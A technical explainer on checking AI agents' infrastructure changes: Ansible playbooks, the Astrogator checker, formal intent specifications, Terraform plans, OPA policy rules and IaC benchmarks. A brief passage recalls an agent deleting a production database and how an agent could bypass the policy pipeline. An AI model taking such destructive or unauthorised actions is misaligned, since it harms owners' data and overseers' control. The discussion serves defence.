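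Some description languages include settings for how to reach the end state. A Kubernetes Deployment can specify how many pods may be missing during an update and how many extra ones Kubernetes may start. It can also set `minReadySeconds`, the field that disappeared in the Kubernetes example above. With a value of 5, a new pod has to stay ready for five seconds before Kubernetes counts it as available and moves on. If an update goes well, deleting that field doesn't change the final pods. But without it, a pod counts as available as soon as it is ready, so a program that crashes after three seconds could replace more of the working copies before anyone notices.

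### Requests that are not states

"Rotate the database password" means replacing the password with a different one. Like a frame condition, this compares two states:

```
password in f(s)  is different from  password in s
```

No idempotent operation can change a password on every run, because f(f(s)) = f(s) means the second run leaves the password as it was. The usual solution is to turn the request into a state, such as "the password is less than 30 days old". A run on day 10 then does nothing, and a run on day 31 sets a new password. How the password is changed still matters, because every program that uses the database needs the new one too. Unless the database accepts both passwords for a while, some connections will fail during the changeover.

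Data migration has a similar problem. Suppose a table has one column for a customer's full name, and the user wants separate columns for first and last names. An empty table with those two columns satisfies the description "the table has a first-name column and a last-name column", but the user also wants the old names correctly divided between them. Migration tools usually handle this with numbered scripts and a record in the database of which ones have run. A tool can then check whether the database is in the state "version 12", but script 12 is still a list of steps that somebody has to write correctly.

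A Kubernetes Job is an object for work that should run once and finish. It starts a pod and is complete when the program inside ends successfully. Applying the same manifest again does nothing while the finished Job still exists. But Kubernetes can delete finished Jobs on a timer, and applying the manifest after that runs the work again. A migration that runs as a Job should therefore be safe to repeat.

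A diagnosis produces an answer and may not need to change anything. For the question "why is the site slow?", the only condition on the system is a frame condition that nothing in it should change. Desired-state tools are little help here, so the agent has to run commands to read logs and measurements. A read-only account enforces the condition better than instructions do, but it also prevents steps such as turning on more detailed logging.

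Restarting a service is also an event. A web server often reads its settings only when it starts, so it should restart after its settings file changes and otherwise keep running. Ansible does this with *handlers*, which Ansible's *Handlers* defines as tasks that run only when another task notifies them. The task that changes the file notifies the handler, which by default runs at the end of the play (the group of tasks it belongs to).

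The delay can leave a restart undone. If a later task in the play fails, Ansible skips the handler on that machine by default. The administrator fixes the problem and runs the playbook again:

| Run | Settings file | Later task | Restart | Web server uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "changed", notifies the handler | fails | skipped | old settings |
| 2 | "ok", no notification | succeeds | none | old settings |

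The second run reports success and the file is correct, but the server keeps its old settings until something else restarts it, possibly months later. Ansible's `--force-handlers` option runs the handler even after a failure, unless the machine has become unreachable. An agent that repeats a failed playbook until it succeeds needs either this option or a separate check of when the server last started.

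### What shell steps take away

Where no module fits, an author can fall back on a shell step. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *MicroRemed*, test whether language models can repair faulty systems by writing Ansible playbooks. The paper recommends playbooks because they specify a desired state rather than commands. Its own example, which deals with an overloaded service, consists of three shell steps. Shortened and slightly rearranged, they are:

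```
- name: Measure the load
  register: cpu_load
  shell: "top -bn1 | ..."

- name: Scale the service
  when: cpu_load.stdout | float > 80.0
  shell: "kubectl scale deployment my-service --replicas=4"

- name: Notify the monitoring system
  shell: "curl -X POST ... 'scale-up executed'"
```

A playbook written this way gets almost none of Ansible's usual checks. In check mode, Ansible doesn't run the first command, which measures the load, so it can't evaluate the condition in the second task or predict what that task would do. Ansible lists the shell module as having no support for before-and-after comparisons. In a real run, Ansible marks every shell step it runs as "changed" by default, including the one that only measures the load.

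The commands also have faults that the format doesn't prevent. The third task has no condition, so it reports a scale-up even when the load was low and the second task didn't run. The second task sets the number of replicas to four, so if an autoscaler had already raised it to six, the task would remove two replicas from an overloaded service.

Ansible's *k8s scale module* describes `k8s_scale`, a module for the second task that does the same job as `kubectl scale` and supports check mode. It compares the current number of replicas with the requested one, so it can report "ok" when there is nothing to do. By default it also waits for the replicas to become ready. The `current_replicas` option makes it act only if the service has the number of replicas the author expected, which would prevent the accidental reduction from six to four.

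Two playbooks that an agent wrote during the tests have further problems. Zhang and colleagues had overloaded the processor in one pod of a news service. The agent inspected the system and found one replica, with a limit of half a processor core and no autoscaler. It then wrote a playbook that used `kubectl scale` to request three replicas.

With a shell step, whoever writes the playbook also has to define what counts as a change or a failure. The agent defined the step as "changed" if the command's error output contained "scaled to". `kubectl` normally prints that message to standard output when scaling succeeds, so Ansible would report "ok" even after the number of replicas had tripled. The agent also set `ignore_errors`, which tells Ansible to continue if the command fails.

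The last task was meant to verify the result, but it read `spec.replicas`, which shows only the requested number of pods. The fault remained because the overload was inside the original pod, and adding two more pods did not relieve it.

The agent's second playbook raised the processor limit to one full core and restarted the service. This worked, and Zhang and colleagues credit the higher limit. But both steps also replace the pod that contained the fault, which may have been enough on its own. The playbook's verification task would probably fail even after a successful change, because it required the limit to be exactly `1000m`, and Kubernetes normally shortens that value to `1`.

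The agent's instructions also covered how to make the repair: it was to keep online services running without interruption and not use restarts as its main strategy. Zhang and colleagues describe their final check as 100% accurate, but for this type of fault it covers only the affected service's processor figures, so a repair that took the service down for a minute would pass as easily as one that didn't.

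If the agent's first playbook had used `k8s_scale` instead of the shell command, it would have produced a usable preview, reported the change accurately, and waited for three working pods. It would still have left the fault in place, because three replicas was the wrong state to specify.

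## Checking a description against the user's request

A tool can carry out a description perfectly and still do the wrong thing, as with the three replicas of the overloaded news service. In another example, Councilman and colleagues asked six language models to copy `/scratch/file.txt` to `/home/user/data.txt`, one of 21 tasks in their study. In Ansible, this could mean duplicating the file on the target, sending it from the controller to the target, or fetching it from the target to the controller. The researchers meant the first. For a request of this form, all six models wrote only code that sends the file from the controller, perhaps because Ansible's `copy` module does that by default. None of the 60 playbooks for the task was correct, although a playbook with this mistake can have valid syntax, be idempotent and leave every other file alone.

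### Why the user has to confirm the condition

Councilman and colleagues put the problem in terms of sets. Let U be the set of programs that the user would accept. No software can test whether a program p belongs to U, because U exists only in the user's head. Users who don't know Ansible can't test it by reading p either. A formal condition s helps because software can test whether p satisfies it. Let Sat(s) be the set of programs that do:

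```
What the user wants:          p is in U
What software can check:      p is in Sat(s)
What a good condition gives:  every program in U is also in Sat(s)
```

Sat(s) is normally larger than U because requests leave details open. Someone who asks for a file at `/some/path` may care about its owner, permissions and contents without mentioning them. The user therefore has to confirm the condition s and, afterwards, any choices that p makes beyond s.

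Tests can't replace checking the description against the user's request, because someone still has to decide whether the tests match what the user intended. A test can also pass when the condition it is meant to check is false. For example, running `import numpy` in Python to check whether the numerical library numpy is installed will succeed without the library if the current directory contains a file called `numpy.py`.

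### From a request to a formal query

Astrogator is the playbook checker that Councilman and colleagues built. It compares a playbook with a *formal query*, a short text in restricted English with an exact meaning. For the request "For Debian and RedHat based systems, install numpy", which names two families of Linux, the query is:

```
if os is Debian based or os is RedHat based then install numpy
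```

The query contains no package names, because a user could approve a wrong one without noticing. On Debian, for example, the NumPy package is called `python3-numpy`, not `numpy`. Astrogator looks up such details in a *knowledge base*, a list of package names, file locations and similar facts that the researchers compiled by hand.

Astrogator then translates both the query and the playbook into the *state calculus*, a small language for describing changes to a system. The calculus has elements, such as files and packages, which either exist or don't, and attributes, such as a file's owner or the machine's operating system, which have values. The Debian part of the query becomes roughly this:

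```
if os = Debian:
    add package(python3-numpy)
    package(python3-numpy).manager <- apt
```

To translate a playbook, Astrogator needs a description of each module in similar terms. The researchers wrote these by hand too, because the modules' code is too detailed and their documentation too informal. A simplified description of `copy` takes 18 lines.

### Matching the changes

Suppose a model's playbook has a single task, which installs `numpy` with pip. Astrogator doesn't run it on a machine. It uses *symbolic execution*, which means working through a program with placeholders for unknown values. If the program tests something unknown, Astrogator follows both branches and records what each one assumes. The result is a list of cases, shown here without the systems for which the query requires nothing:

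| | Assumed at the start | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Query, Debian case | Debian | adds `python3-numpy` with apt |
| Query, Red Hat case | Red Hat | adds numpy's Red Hat package |
| Playbook, only case | nothing about the system | adds `numpy` with pip |

For each case of the query, Astrogator looks for a case of the playbook that could start on the same machine and makes at least the same changes. The playbook never checks the operating system, so its only case covers Debian, but it makes a different change from the one in the query's Debian case. Astrogator therefore rejects the playbook. The rejection is correct because Debian blocks pip from installing Python packages for the whole system. All 60 playbooks the models wrote for this task were wrong, and Astrogator rejected every one.

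A playbook may assume or do more than the query requires. For example, some playbooks for downloading a code repository first install git, while others assume it is already installed. Either could suit the user, depending on the machine and on whether Ansible may act as administrator. Astrogator accepts both versions and lists the extra assumption or action for the user to review. The user therefore doesn't need to know in advance that the generated code will depend on git and mention it in the query. Rehearsal, which also analyses code without running it, needs no query because it only compares a manifest with itself.

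Astrogator compares changes and not final states because it allows these extra assumptions. Suppose the query is to create a file, and the playbook only checks that the file exists:

| | Assumed at the start | Change | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | nothing | creates the file | file exists |
| Playbook | file exists | none | file exists |

The final states are the same, so comparing them would accept a playbook that does nothing, while comparing changes rejects it. Comparing changes doesn't penalise modules that skip unnecessary work, because Astrogator's description of a module records the value it sets, even if the machine already had that value.

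### Results on 1,260 playbooks

The 21 tasks came mainly from popular questions on Stack Overflow and the Ansible Forum. The researchers' own solutions needed fewer than two Ansible tasks on average. The researchers tested the generated playbooks by running them on fresh virtual machines with up to three versions of Linux, and counted a playbook as correct only if it passed every test on every system. For one task, they had to judge the playbooks by reading them.

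Only 334 of the 1,260 were correct. GPT-4 got 108 of its 210 right, and the five small open models got 226 of 1,050. Those scores are history, but Astrogator's mistakes are still informative:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct playbooks | 277 | 57 | 334 |
| Incorrect playbooks | 70 | 856 | 926 |

Astrogator accepted 83% of the correct playbooks and rejected 92% of the incorrect ones. The researchers wrote all 21 queries by hand and didn't ask any users to confirm them, so these figures measure only how well Astrogator checks a playbook against a query.

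Of the 57 correct playbooks that Astrogator rejected, 18 used features it doesn't support, including nine that used shell commands. The other 39 failed because the knowledge base gives only one answer where several are right. For the LC_ALL task, Astrogator accepted only 5 of the 27 correct playbooks, mostly because it checked for the line `LC_ALL=C` and rejected the equivalent `LC_ALL="C"`. Adding more answers to the knowledge base wouldn't be enough to fix this, because a placeholder in a query currently stands for any value at all. Astrogator would also need a second kind of placeholder that stands for one of several acceptable values.

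Astrogator accepted 70 incorrect playbooks, 61 of which would have worked under assumptions that were false on the test machines. For example, some made a nonexistent user the owner of a new directory. The file-copying task alone produced 49 of the 70. Its query requires the new file to have the contents of `/scratch/file.txt` on the target, but the playbooks use the file at that path on the controller. Astrogator can match the playbooks to the query by assuming that the two files are identical, which is logically possible but which no user would expect.

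Astrogator lists such assumptions in its output, but the researchers accepted every match in the evaluation without reviewing the assumptions. The 61 errors therefore reflect the checker's performance without the user review it was designed for. Excluding the copying task, 277 of the 298 accepted playbooks (93%) were correct.

A user might not have caught the copying mistake at the first step, though, because the query for that task, like the original request, doesn't specify the computer. The query is `copy file from "/scratch/file.txt" to "/home/user/data.txt"`, although the query language has the words "remote" and "controller" for this purpose.

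Seven more of the accepted playbooks also did something the user wouldn't want. Four overwrote a file that they should have created only if it was missing, and three restarted the machine even when it wasn't necessary. The queries lacked a frame condition, which states what must stay unchanged. Councilman and colleagues suggest reading "if the file does not exist, create it" as also meaning "otherwise do not modify it", which would have caught all seven.

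The last two errors came from gaps in Astrogator's model of Ansible. One playbook gave a setting an invalid value that Astrogator doesn't check, and another used a `lineinfile` option that behaves differently from how the researchers understood its documentation. As with the bug that remained after Anvil's proof, the reasoning was valid but the model of the software was wrong.

Astrogator's hand-written parts limit it mainly to files, packages and user accounts. *SLMFix* (2025) uses it for the simpler job of finding undefined variables and unsuitable module arguments in generated playbooks. This requires no query and doesn't check the user's intent.

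### What an acceptance is worth

Of the 347 playbooks that Astrogator accepted, 277 were correct, or 79.8%. This figure depends heavily on the models that wrote them. Let q be the share of playbooks that are correct before any checking. With Astrogator's error rates, the share of accepted playbooks that are correct is:

```
0.829 × q / (0.829 × q + 0.076 × (1 − q))
```

| Correct before checking | Correct among accepted | Correct among rejected |
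|---|---|---|
| 26.5% (the six models) | 80% | 6% |
| 50% | 92% | 16% |
| 90% | 99% | 62% |

Suppose a better model writes 1,000 playbooks, of which 900 are correct. Astrogator would accept about 746 of the correct ones and 8 of the 100 incorrect ones, so about 99% of accepted playbooks would be correct. But it would also reject 246 playbooks, of which 154 would be correct. Most rejections would therefore be false alarms, whereas in the experiment nearly all rejected playbooks were bad. An agent that rewrote every rejected playbook would mostly be rewriting ones that already worked. If the knowledge base could give several answers, and this prevented the kind of false rejection it caused 39 times in the experiment, only about a third of the rejections would be false alarms.

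The 99% figure also depends on Astrogator catching a better model's mistakes as often as it caught those of the six models. That is doubtful, because 643 of the 926 incorrect playbooks had syntax errors or failed while running. A better model probably makes fewer such errors, so a larger share of its mistakes may be misreadings like the one in the copying task. If Astrogator accepted half of the incorrect playbooks, 94% of accepted playbooks would be correct, which is not much better than the 90% before checking.

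### Can people confirm a condition?

Astrogator relies on users to notice a wrong query. An experiment in *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) gives some reason for concern. They asked 62 people whether certain rules would guarantee that a team of robots won a game of capture the flag. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that hold over time. Each person judged 30 cases, with three possible answers for each. The average score was 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

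Translating the symbols into English made no significant difference, although people preferred it. Participants also tended to approve the rules. They were usually right about valid ones, but usually wrong about rules that allowed the team to lose. The 13 people who knew formal methods were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

Reading `set environment variable LC_ALL to "C"` is much easier than imagining every game that a set of rules permits, so the 45% figure probably doesn't apply here. The tendency to approve is more worrying, because the confirmation is meant to catch a wrong query. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people several versions and asking which is valid, or adding examples of what each version allows.

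*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes TiCoder, a system that has a model write several candidate programs, finds an input for which their results differ, and asks the user which result is right. If the request is to find the shared elements of two lists, TiCoder might ask whether `[1,2,2]` and `[2,2,3]` should give `[2,2]`. If the user says no, it discards the programs that keep duplicates. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder.

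A similar question for LC_ALL would be whether a background service should also get the value "C". The answer would settle what "system-wide" means in the request. But TiCoder can only find questions on which the candidate programs give different results, and all six models interpreted the copying request the same way.

Examples can also test the condition itself. Lahiri calls a condition sound if it accepts every correct example, and measures its completeness by how many of those examples it rejects when their results are changed to wrong ones. The condition "some line reads `LC_ALL=C`" is incomplete, because it still accepts the file after a colleague adds an LC_ALL line with a different value at the end. The condition "the last LC_ALL line reads `LC_ALL=C`" rejects that file.

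Experts can overlook such gaps. Lahiri cites a condition that GPT-4 wrote for the shared-elements task. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list satisfied it whatever the two input lists contained.

### Translating requests automatically

Councilman and colleagues expect language models to write the formal queries eventually, but they didn't test this. They warn that a mistake in the query would produce a guarantee about the wrong thing.

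Seeing the code may lead a model to make mistakes in the condition for checking it. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tests models that see an incorrect program while they write this condition. It proposes that the model first work out the expected conditions from the request alone. An agent could do the same by writing its query before its playbook.

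Another precaution is to translate the condition back into plain English. In *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026), one model writes the translation without seeing the original request, and a second model checks whether the translation means the same as the request. For LC_ALL, the translation might be "the file `/etc/environment` contains the line `LC_ALL=C`". The second model would detect the mismatch with the request only if it used the fact that background services don't normally get their settings from that file.

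In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) have a model write ten formulas for the same sentence and then rank them by strength. They apply this to security rules for Amazon's cloud, where each formula becomes a policy check of the kind experts usually write by hand. The formula has to be *sufficient*, meaning every configuration it allows also satisfies the original rule. If it is too strict, it blocks some good configurations, but if it is too weak, it lets a bad one through.

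One of the rules requires logging for all methods in an API Gateway stage. API Gateway is an Amazon service that receives requests for other programs, a stage is one deployed version of such an interface, and methods are the operations it offers. The ten formulas had four different meanings. These were the two most common:

```
A (3 formulas):  the stage has at least one method, and every method has logging
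B (4 formulas):  if the stage has any methods, every method has logging
```

A simple vote would choose B. Acar and Goldweber's system works as follows:

1. A logic solver, the kind of program that Rehearsal uses, groups the formulas by meaning and finds which ones imply others. Here A implies B, so A is stronger.
2. The search starts from the strongest formulas and considers each weaker one in turn.
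3. For the step from A to B, the solver works out the difference, "B and not A". These are the configurations that only B allows, which here means stages with no methods.
4. A language model answers five times whether all configurations in the difference satisfy the original sentence. The search moves to B only if most of the answers are yes.

The model found no reason to count a stage without methods as compliant, so the search stayed at A. This was correct because Amazon's rule treats a stage with no logging configured as a violation.

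If A is sufficient, the model needs to judge only the configurations that satisfy B but not A. If all of those are acceptable, B is sufficient too. Wrongly refusing a step leaves the formula stricter than necessary, and only wrongly approving one can make it unsafe.

A second search works upwards from the weakest formulas to find the strongest one that the sentence definitely requires. For the logging rule, this is B. The two results differ in what the sentence leaves open, which gives a precise question to ask the user: should a stage with no methods pass?

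Acar and Goldweber tried the system on 64 rules. For 44 of them, all ten formulas had the same meaning. For the other 20, the researchers deployed good and bad configurations to Amazon's cloud to establish what each rule allows, and an expert judged the chosen formulas:

| Method | Matches the expert's formula | Safe but stricter | Unsafe | Rejects every formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by strength | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
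| Most common meaning | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Model picks the most consistent formula | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Model judges each whole formula | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The first and last methods used the same model, so asking about small differences seems to have helped a great deal. A perfect safety record on 20 cases is still limited evidence, because a method that fails one time in ten would have a 12% chance of getting all 20 right.

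A larger test used 152 statements, including altered versions of the original rules. In three cases the model had wrongly approved a step, and in ten none of the formulas was sufficient. The software should have reported that it had no answer for those ten, but it gave a formula anyway because it starts from the strongest formulas without checking them. Acar and Goldweber count the ten as abstentions and report that at least 149 of 152 results, or 98%, were safe. If the ten are counted as the software's actual output, the figure falls to 139, or 91%, which is more relevant to anyone who uses the software as it is. Both figures could be too high, because the researchers inspected only the results that a model had flagged.

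Two of the three wrong approvals involved an encryption setting that has to be `ENABLED`. The model also accepted `enabled`, since the sentence didn't mention capital letters, but the lower-case value doesn't turn encryption on. A list of permitted values, like the facts in Astrogator's knowledge base, might have prevented these errors.

Acar and Goldweber acknowledge that "no proof can show that a formula captures an English sentence." The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the formulas, judged the differences and flagged suspicious results, so a single misreading could get past all three steps. The 44 rules with only one meaning carry the same risk, because the models in the Astrogator experiment also agreed on how to copy a file and were all wrong.

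Choosing the stricter formula is also less safe for a description than for a policy check. For LC_ALL, a strict condition might require the value "C" for every login session and background service, while a weaker one might require it only for login sessions. A policy check that uses the strict condition can at worst block an acceptable configuration, but a description that uses it would make a tool change the settings of services the user may have wanted to leave alone. The agent would do better to ask the user whether background services should get the value too.

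## Checking the planned changes before they are applied

A description can match the user's request word for word and still do harm on a particular system. Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to encrypt the disk of the shop's database. The agent adds the last line of this shortened Terraform entry:

```
resource "aws_db_instance" "shop" {
  engine            = "postgres"
  instance_class    = "db.t3.small"
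  allocated_storage = 20
  storage_encrypted = true
}
```

This change forces a replacement, so the shop would end up with an empty database. Four kinds of check can run before the apply, and they give different answers for this change:

| Check | Reads | Can catch | Misses | The encryption change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax and schema | The description and the provider's schema | Invented attribute names, values of the wrong type | Anything that depends on what already exists | Passes |
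| Plan | Also the state file and live attributes | Deletions and replacements | Requests that AWS will refuse | Shows a replacement |
| Policy check | The plan and a set of written rules | Changes that break a rule | Harm that no rule covers, values not yet known | Fails, given a suitable rule |
| Trial deployment | Responses from a separate cloud account | Refused requests | Effects on existing data | Passes |

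### Syntax, schema and plan

`terraform validate` is the quickest check. According to HashiCorp's *terraform validate command*, it tests whether the configuration has valid syntax and is consistent, including attribute names and value types. If the agent had written `encrypt_storage = true`, it would report an error, because the provider's schema has no such attribute. But it doesn't contact AWS or read the state file, so it can't detect that an unencrypted database already exists. It changes nothing, so an agent can safely run it after every edit.

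*How to Govern AI-Generated Infrastructure with Policy as Code and OPA* (Adeniyi, 2026) quotes the security company Veracode as saying that syntax is "effectively solved" in AI-written code. Schemas are harder to get right because Terraform has more than 1,000 types of AWS resource, each with its own attributes, and some of these change between versions of the provider.

The plan adds the state file and the live attributes, and shows the problem:

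```
# aws_db_instance.shop must be replaced
    ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

A supervisor who reads this carefully will stop the change. In a plan with 80 other changes, they could easily overlook it.

### A rule against deleting databases

A policy check tests a plan against written rules, so it doesn't depend on someone noticing one line. Open Policy Agent, or OPA, is a widely used program for this, and its rules are in a language called Rego. This rule rejects any plan that deletes a database of the type in the example:

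```
package databases

deny contains msg if {
  some r in input.resource_changes
  r.type == "aws_db_instance"
  "delete" in r.change.actions
  msg := sprintf("%s would be deleted", [r.address])
}
```

Three commands save a plan, convert it to JSON (a text format that programs can read easily) and apply the rule:

```
terraform plan -out=tfplan
terraform show -json tfplan > plan.json
opa eval --format raw --data rule.rego --input plan.json data.databases.deny
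```

HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* lists the parts of the JSON file. The rule needs only `resource_changes`, which describes each planned action. Suppose the plan also creates a web server:

```
{"resource_changes": [
  {"address": "aws_db_instance.shop",
   "type": "aws_db_instance",
   "change": {"actions": ["delete", "create"]}},
  {"address": "aws_instance.web[2]",
   "type": "aws_instance",
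   "change": {"actions": ["create"]}}
]}
```

OPA tries the rule on each entry and adds a message only if every condition holds. The web server has the wrong type. The database has the right type, and its list of actions contains "delete", so OPA prints:

```
["aws_db_instance.shop would be deleted"]
```

By default, `opa eval` only reports this. The pipeline, meaning the script that runs the commands, has to stop if the list isn't empty.

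The word `in` matters here. A rule that required the actions to equal `["delete"]` would catch a plain deletion but miss a replacement, which has two actions. The version above gives these results:

| Planned change to the database | Actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove its entry | delete | Rejected |
| Encrypt its disk | delete, create | Rejected |
| The same, with `create_before_destroy` | create, delete | Rejected |
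| Give it more memory | update | Allowed |
| Turn off its deletion protection | update | Allowed |

The last row is a gap because an agent could then delete the database without using Terraform. The rule also misses other database types, such as `aws_rds_cluster`. More conditions could cover the protection setting and these other types, but only for changes made through Terraform.

A plan for `terraform destroy` lists its deletions in the same way, so this rule would have rejected the plan that deleted the DataTalks.Club database. But that agent could run Terraform without going through a pipeline. For the rule to be reliable, only the pipeline should hold the production credentials, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit the rule.

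### Values that nobody knows yet

Some attributes have no value until the cloud provider creates the resource. Terraform shows them in the plan as "(known after apply)" and leaves them out of the planned values in the JSON file. A rule that refers to one of them can reject an acceptable change or allow one it should reject.

Suppose a company forbids databases on port 5432, the standard port for PostgreSQL, and requires each database to use an encryption key that the company controls. An agent describes a new database and a new key for it, and doesn't specify a port. The plan contains neither the port nor the key's identifier, since AWS will supply both. Two natural conditions for rejecting a plan then behave like this:

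```
r.change.after.port == 5432        # not satisfied: there is no port to compare
not r.change.after.kms_key_id      # satisfied: there is no key identifier
```

The port condition accepts the plan, and AWS then chooses 5432. The key condition rejects the plan, although the description is correct. The usual fix for the port is to require an explicit number in the description, so that the plan contains it. For the key, the rule can check the JSON file's separate list of attributes whose values are still unknown.

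Terraform now has its own policy language, Terraform policy, which can also run checks after an apply. It was in public beta in July 2026, according to InfoQ's *Terraform Introduces tfpolicy, an HCL-based Policy-as-Code Framework* (2026). IBM, which owns HashiCorp, announced its general release on 26 October in a post by Chen (2026), *Terraform advances infrastructure lifecycle management for the agentic era*. Authors write the rules in the same language as Terraform descriptions. HashiCorp's *Terraform policy* explains that HCP Terraform, the company's hosted service, evaluates each rule as soon as the data for it is available:

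- During setup, rules can check the source and version of providers and modules (reusable pieces of configuration) and block them before Terraform downloads them.
- At plan time, rules can check all the known values and block the change.
- At apply time, rules check the values that were unknown, but only after Terraform has made the change.

In the port example, the team would get a notification that a database is running on port 5432, and someone would have to correct it by hand. That is better than never finding out, but if the database is open to the public, even a few minutes' delay could matter.

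After an apply, a pipeline could export the new state as JSON and run OPA on it. HashiCorp presents its own post-apply checks as something external policy tools can't provide, but their advantage is mainly convenience. Blocking a provider before it is downloaded is more valuable with agents, because a provider is a program that runs with access to the cloud account, and an agent might pick an unfamiliar one.

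Each rule has an enforcement level, which determines whether a violation blocks the change or only produces a warning. Users with the right permission can override some blocks, but an agent's account shouldn't have that permission. The rules cover only resources that Terraform manages. Chen describes a search feature, still in public preview, that checks other resources against the rules before someone imports them.

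### When a saved plan is out of date

A team that checks a plan wants Terraform to make only the changes in that plan. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* recommends saving the plan to a file for this purpose, as the commands above do. `terraform apply tfplan` then makes only those changes. If the pipeline checks `tfplan` but then runs `terraform apply` without the file, Terraform computes a new plan that the pipeline has not checked.

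Terraform also skips the confirmation prompt when applying a saved plan, according to HashiCorp's *Command: apply*. It treats the plan as already approved, perhaps hours earlier.

Terraform does make one check for changes since the plan was saved. A reply to kansberry's *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains that each version of the state file has a serial number, which goes up when Terraform saves new contents, and an identifier called the lineage, which stays the same. The saved plan contains a copy of both, and Terraform refuses to apply the plan if either differs from the current state file.

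This catches other Terraform runs but not changes made outside Terraform. Suppose the shop's web server is too small, and the agent saves a plan to enlarge it:

| Time | Event | Serial number | Server size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent saves a plan to change the size from micro to small | 41 | micro |
| 10:30 | Traffic surges, and a colleague changes the size to large in the AWS console | 41 | large |
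| 11:00 | The pipeline applies the saved plan | 42 | small |

The serial numbers match at 11:00, so Terraform applies the plan. The supervisor approved an increase, but Terraform shrinks a busy server. A new plan at 10:59 would have shown "large -> small".

The check can also be too strict. Applying a change to one unrelated resource raises the serial number and invalidates every other saved plan for that state file. If several agents share a state file, each successful apply forces the others to plan again, which may lead them to skip the saved plan altogether. A better approach is to make a fresh plan just before the apply, rerun the policy check, and ask for a new approval only if the changes differ from those already approved. This shortens the risky interval from an hour to perhaps a minute but can't remove it.

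### Valid, plannable and wrong

*Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) tests how often an agent's description passes the early checks but still fails to do what the user asked. Its benchmark, IaC-Eval v2, contains 186 AWS tasks from an earlier benchmark, IaC-Eval, updated for current versions of Terraform. The update also removed some false failures caused by rules about unknown values. On the original IaC-Eval, GPT-4 solved only 19% of the tasks, compared with 87% on a set of Python problems.

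Each task has a request in English, a reference solution and a set of Rego rules. The rules test whether the plan contains what the user requested, so the policy check is used here as a proxy for the user's intent. An answer goes through `terraform validate`, `terraform plan` and OPA in that order, and Jouini records the first check it fails.

GPT-5.4 ran without help. GPT-4o ran both without help and with three kinds of help, each added to the ones before. The first was retrieval, which let it look up the provider's documentation while writing. The second was repair, which gave it the error messages and up to three more attempts. The third was the text of the Rego rules, which Jouini included in its instructions.

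| Model and help | Passed | Failed validation | Failed plan | Failed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 41.4% | 76 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 62.4% | 28 | 14 | 28 |
| GPT-4o with retrieval | 70.4% | 27 | 19 | 9 |
| The same, with repair | 84.4% | 8 | 7 | 14 |
| The same, with visible rules | 93.0% | 1 | 9 | 3 |

The older model with documentation did better than the newer one without it. Repair then removed most of the remaining validation and plan failures, but policy failures rose from 9 to 14. The reason is that an answer has to pass the first two checks before OPA tests it:

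```
Retrieval only:  186 - 27 - 19 = 140 answers reach OPA,   9 fail (6%)
With repair:     186 -  8 -  7 = 171 answers reach OPA,  14 fail (8%)
```

Another 31 answers reached OPA, and a few of them were wrong in ways that their earlier errors had hidden. The model had not become worse at following requests. A team that fixes its agents' syntax errors can expect a similar rise in policy failures, which isn't in itself a sign that the fix has backfired.

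Eleven of the 14 tasks passed once GPT-4o was given the rules, which required specific names that were not in the requests, such as "example" for a storage bucket. The other three failed because of faults in the benchmark. Two sets of rules contradicted themselves, and one checked the wrong place in the plan. So none of the 14 failures clearly shows that the model misunderstood a request.

GPT-5.4's 28 policy failures are harder to interpret because Jouini doesn't break them down by cause. They make up nearly a fifth of the 144 answers that passed validation and planning, so a valid description with a clean plan is weak evidence that the user will get what they asked for. Even if the 28 include all 14 of the tasks with hidden names or faulty rules, that leaves 14 to explain. Some of those could also involve hidden names that GPT-4o happened to guess.

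Repair mostly worked quickly or not at all. GPT-4o passed 83% of the tasks within two attempts and used all four on another 16%. An error message may say that an argument is "not expected here" without giving the right one, and the agent can't infer a hidden name from the request. After two failures, an agent would probably do better to ask someone.

Jouini treats the run with visible rules as a diagnosis, not a practical method, because the benchmark's rules reveal much of the answer. A company's rule against deleting databases doesn't, so there is usually little reason to hide it from an agent. One risk is that an agent that can read the rule can also see its gaps, such as the database types it doesn't cover.

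### Trial deployment

A trial deployment creates the resources for real in an account where mistakes do little harm. Terraform users can do this with the `terraform test` command, which, according to HashiCorp, creates the resources, tests conditions on them and then destroys them. A trial can reveal that a disk image no longer exists or that a region doesn't offer a service.

*Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes IaCGen, a system built around such trials. The researchers used CloudFormation, Amazon's counterpart to Terraform, because it can remove everything a failed deployment created. A model writes a description, which CloudFormation calls a template. IaCGen checks the template's format and schema, deploys it in an otherwise empty AWS account and returns any error to the model for another attempt. The researchers' 153 tasks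 cover 58 AWS services.

Of the templates that passed the format and schema checks, 42.7% failed when deployed. Repeated attempts largely solved this problem, but most of the resulting templates still didn't match the request:

| Result for the six models | Share |
|---|---|
| Deploys on the first attempt | 25% on average |
| Deploys within 15 attempts, with automatic error messages | 75% on average |
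| Deploys within 25 attempts, with an engineer's hints as well | Over 90% for every model |
| Contains all the required resources | 59% on average |
| Has all the required settings | 41% on average |
| Has both | 25% on average |

The last three rows come from a random sample of 51 tasks, for which an expert listed the required resources and settings. The best model, Claude 3.7, met both requirements in 31% of cases. Some of the gap may come from requests that didn't mention everything on the expert's list, as happened with the hidden names in IaC-Eval v2. The engineer who wrote the hints could also see the correct templates, so the 90% figure is higher than an agent would achieve with ordinary help.

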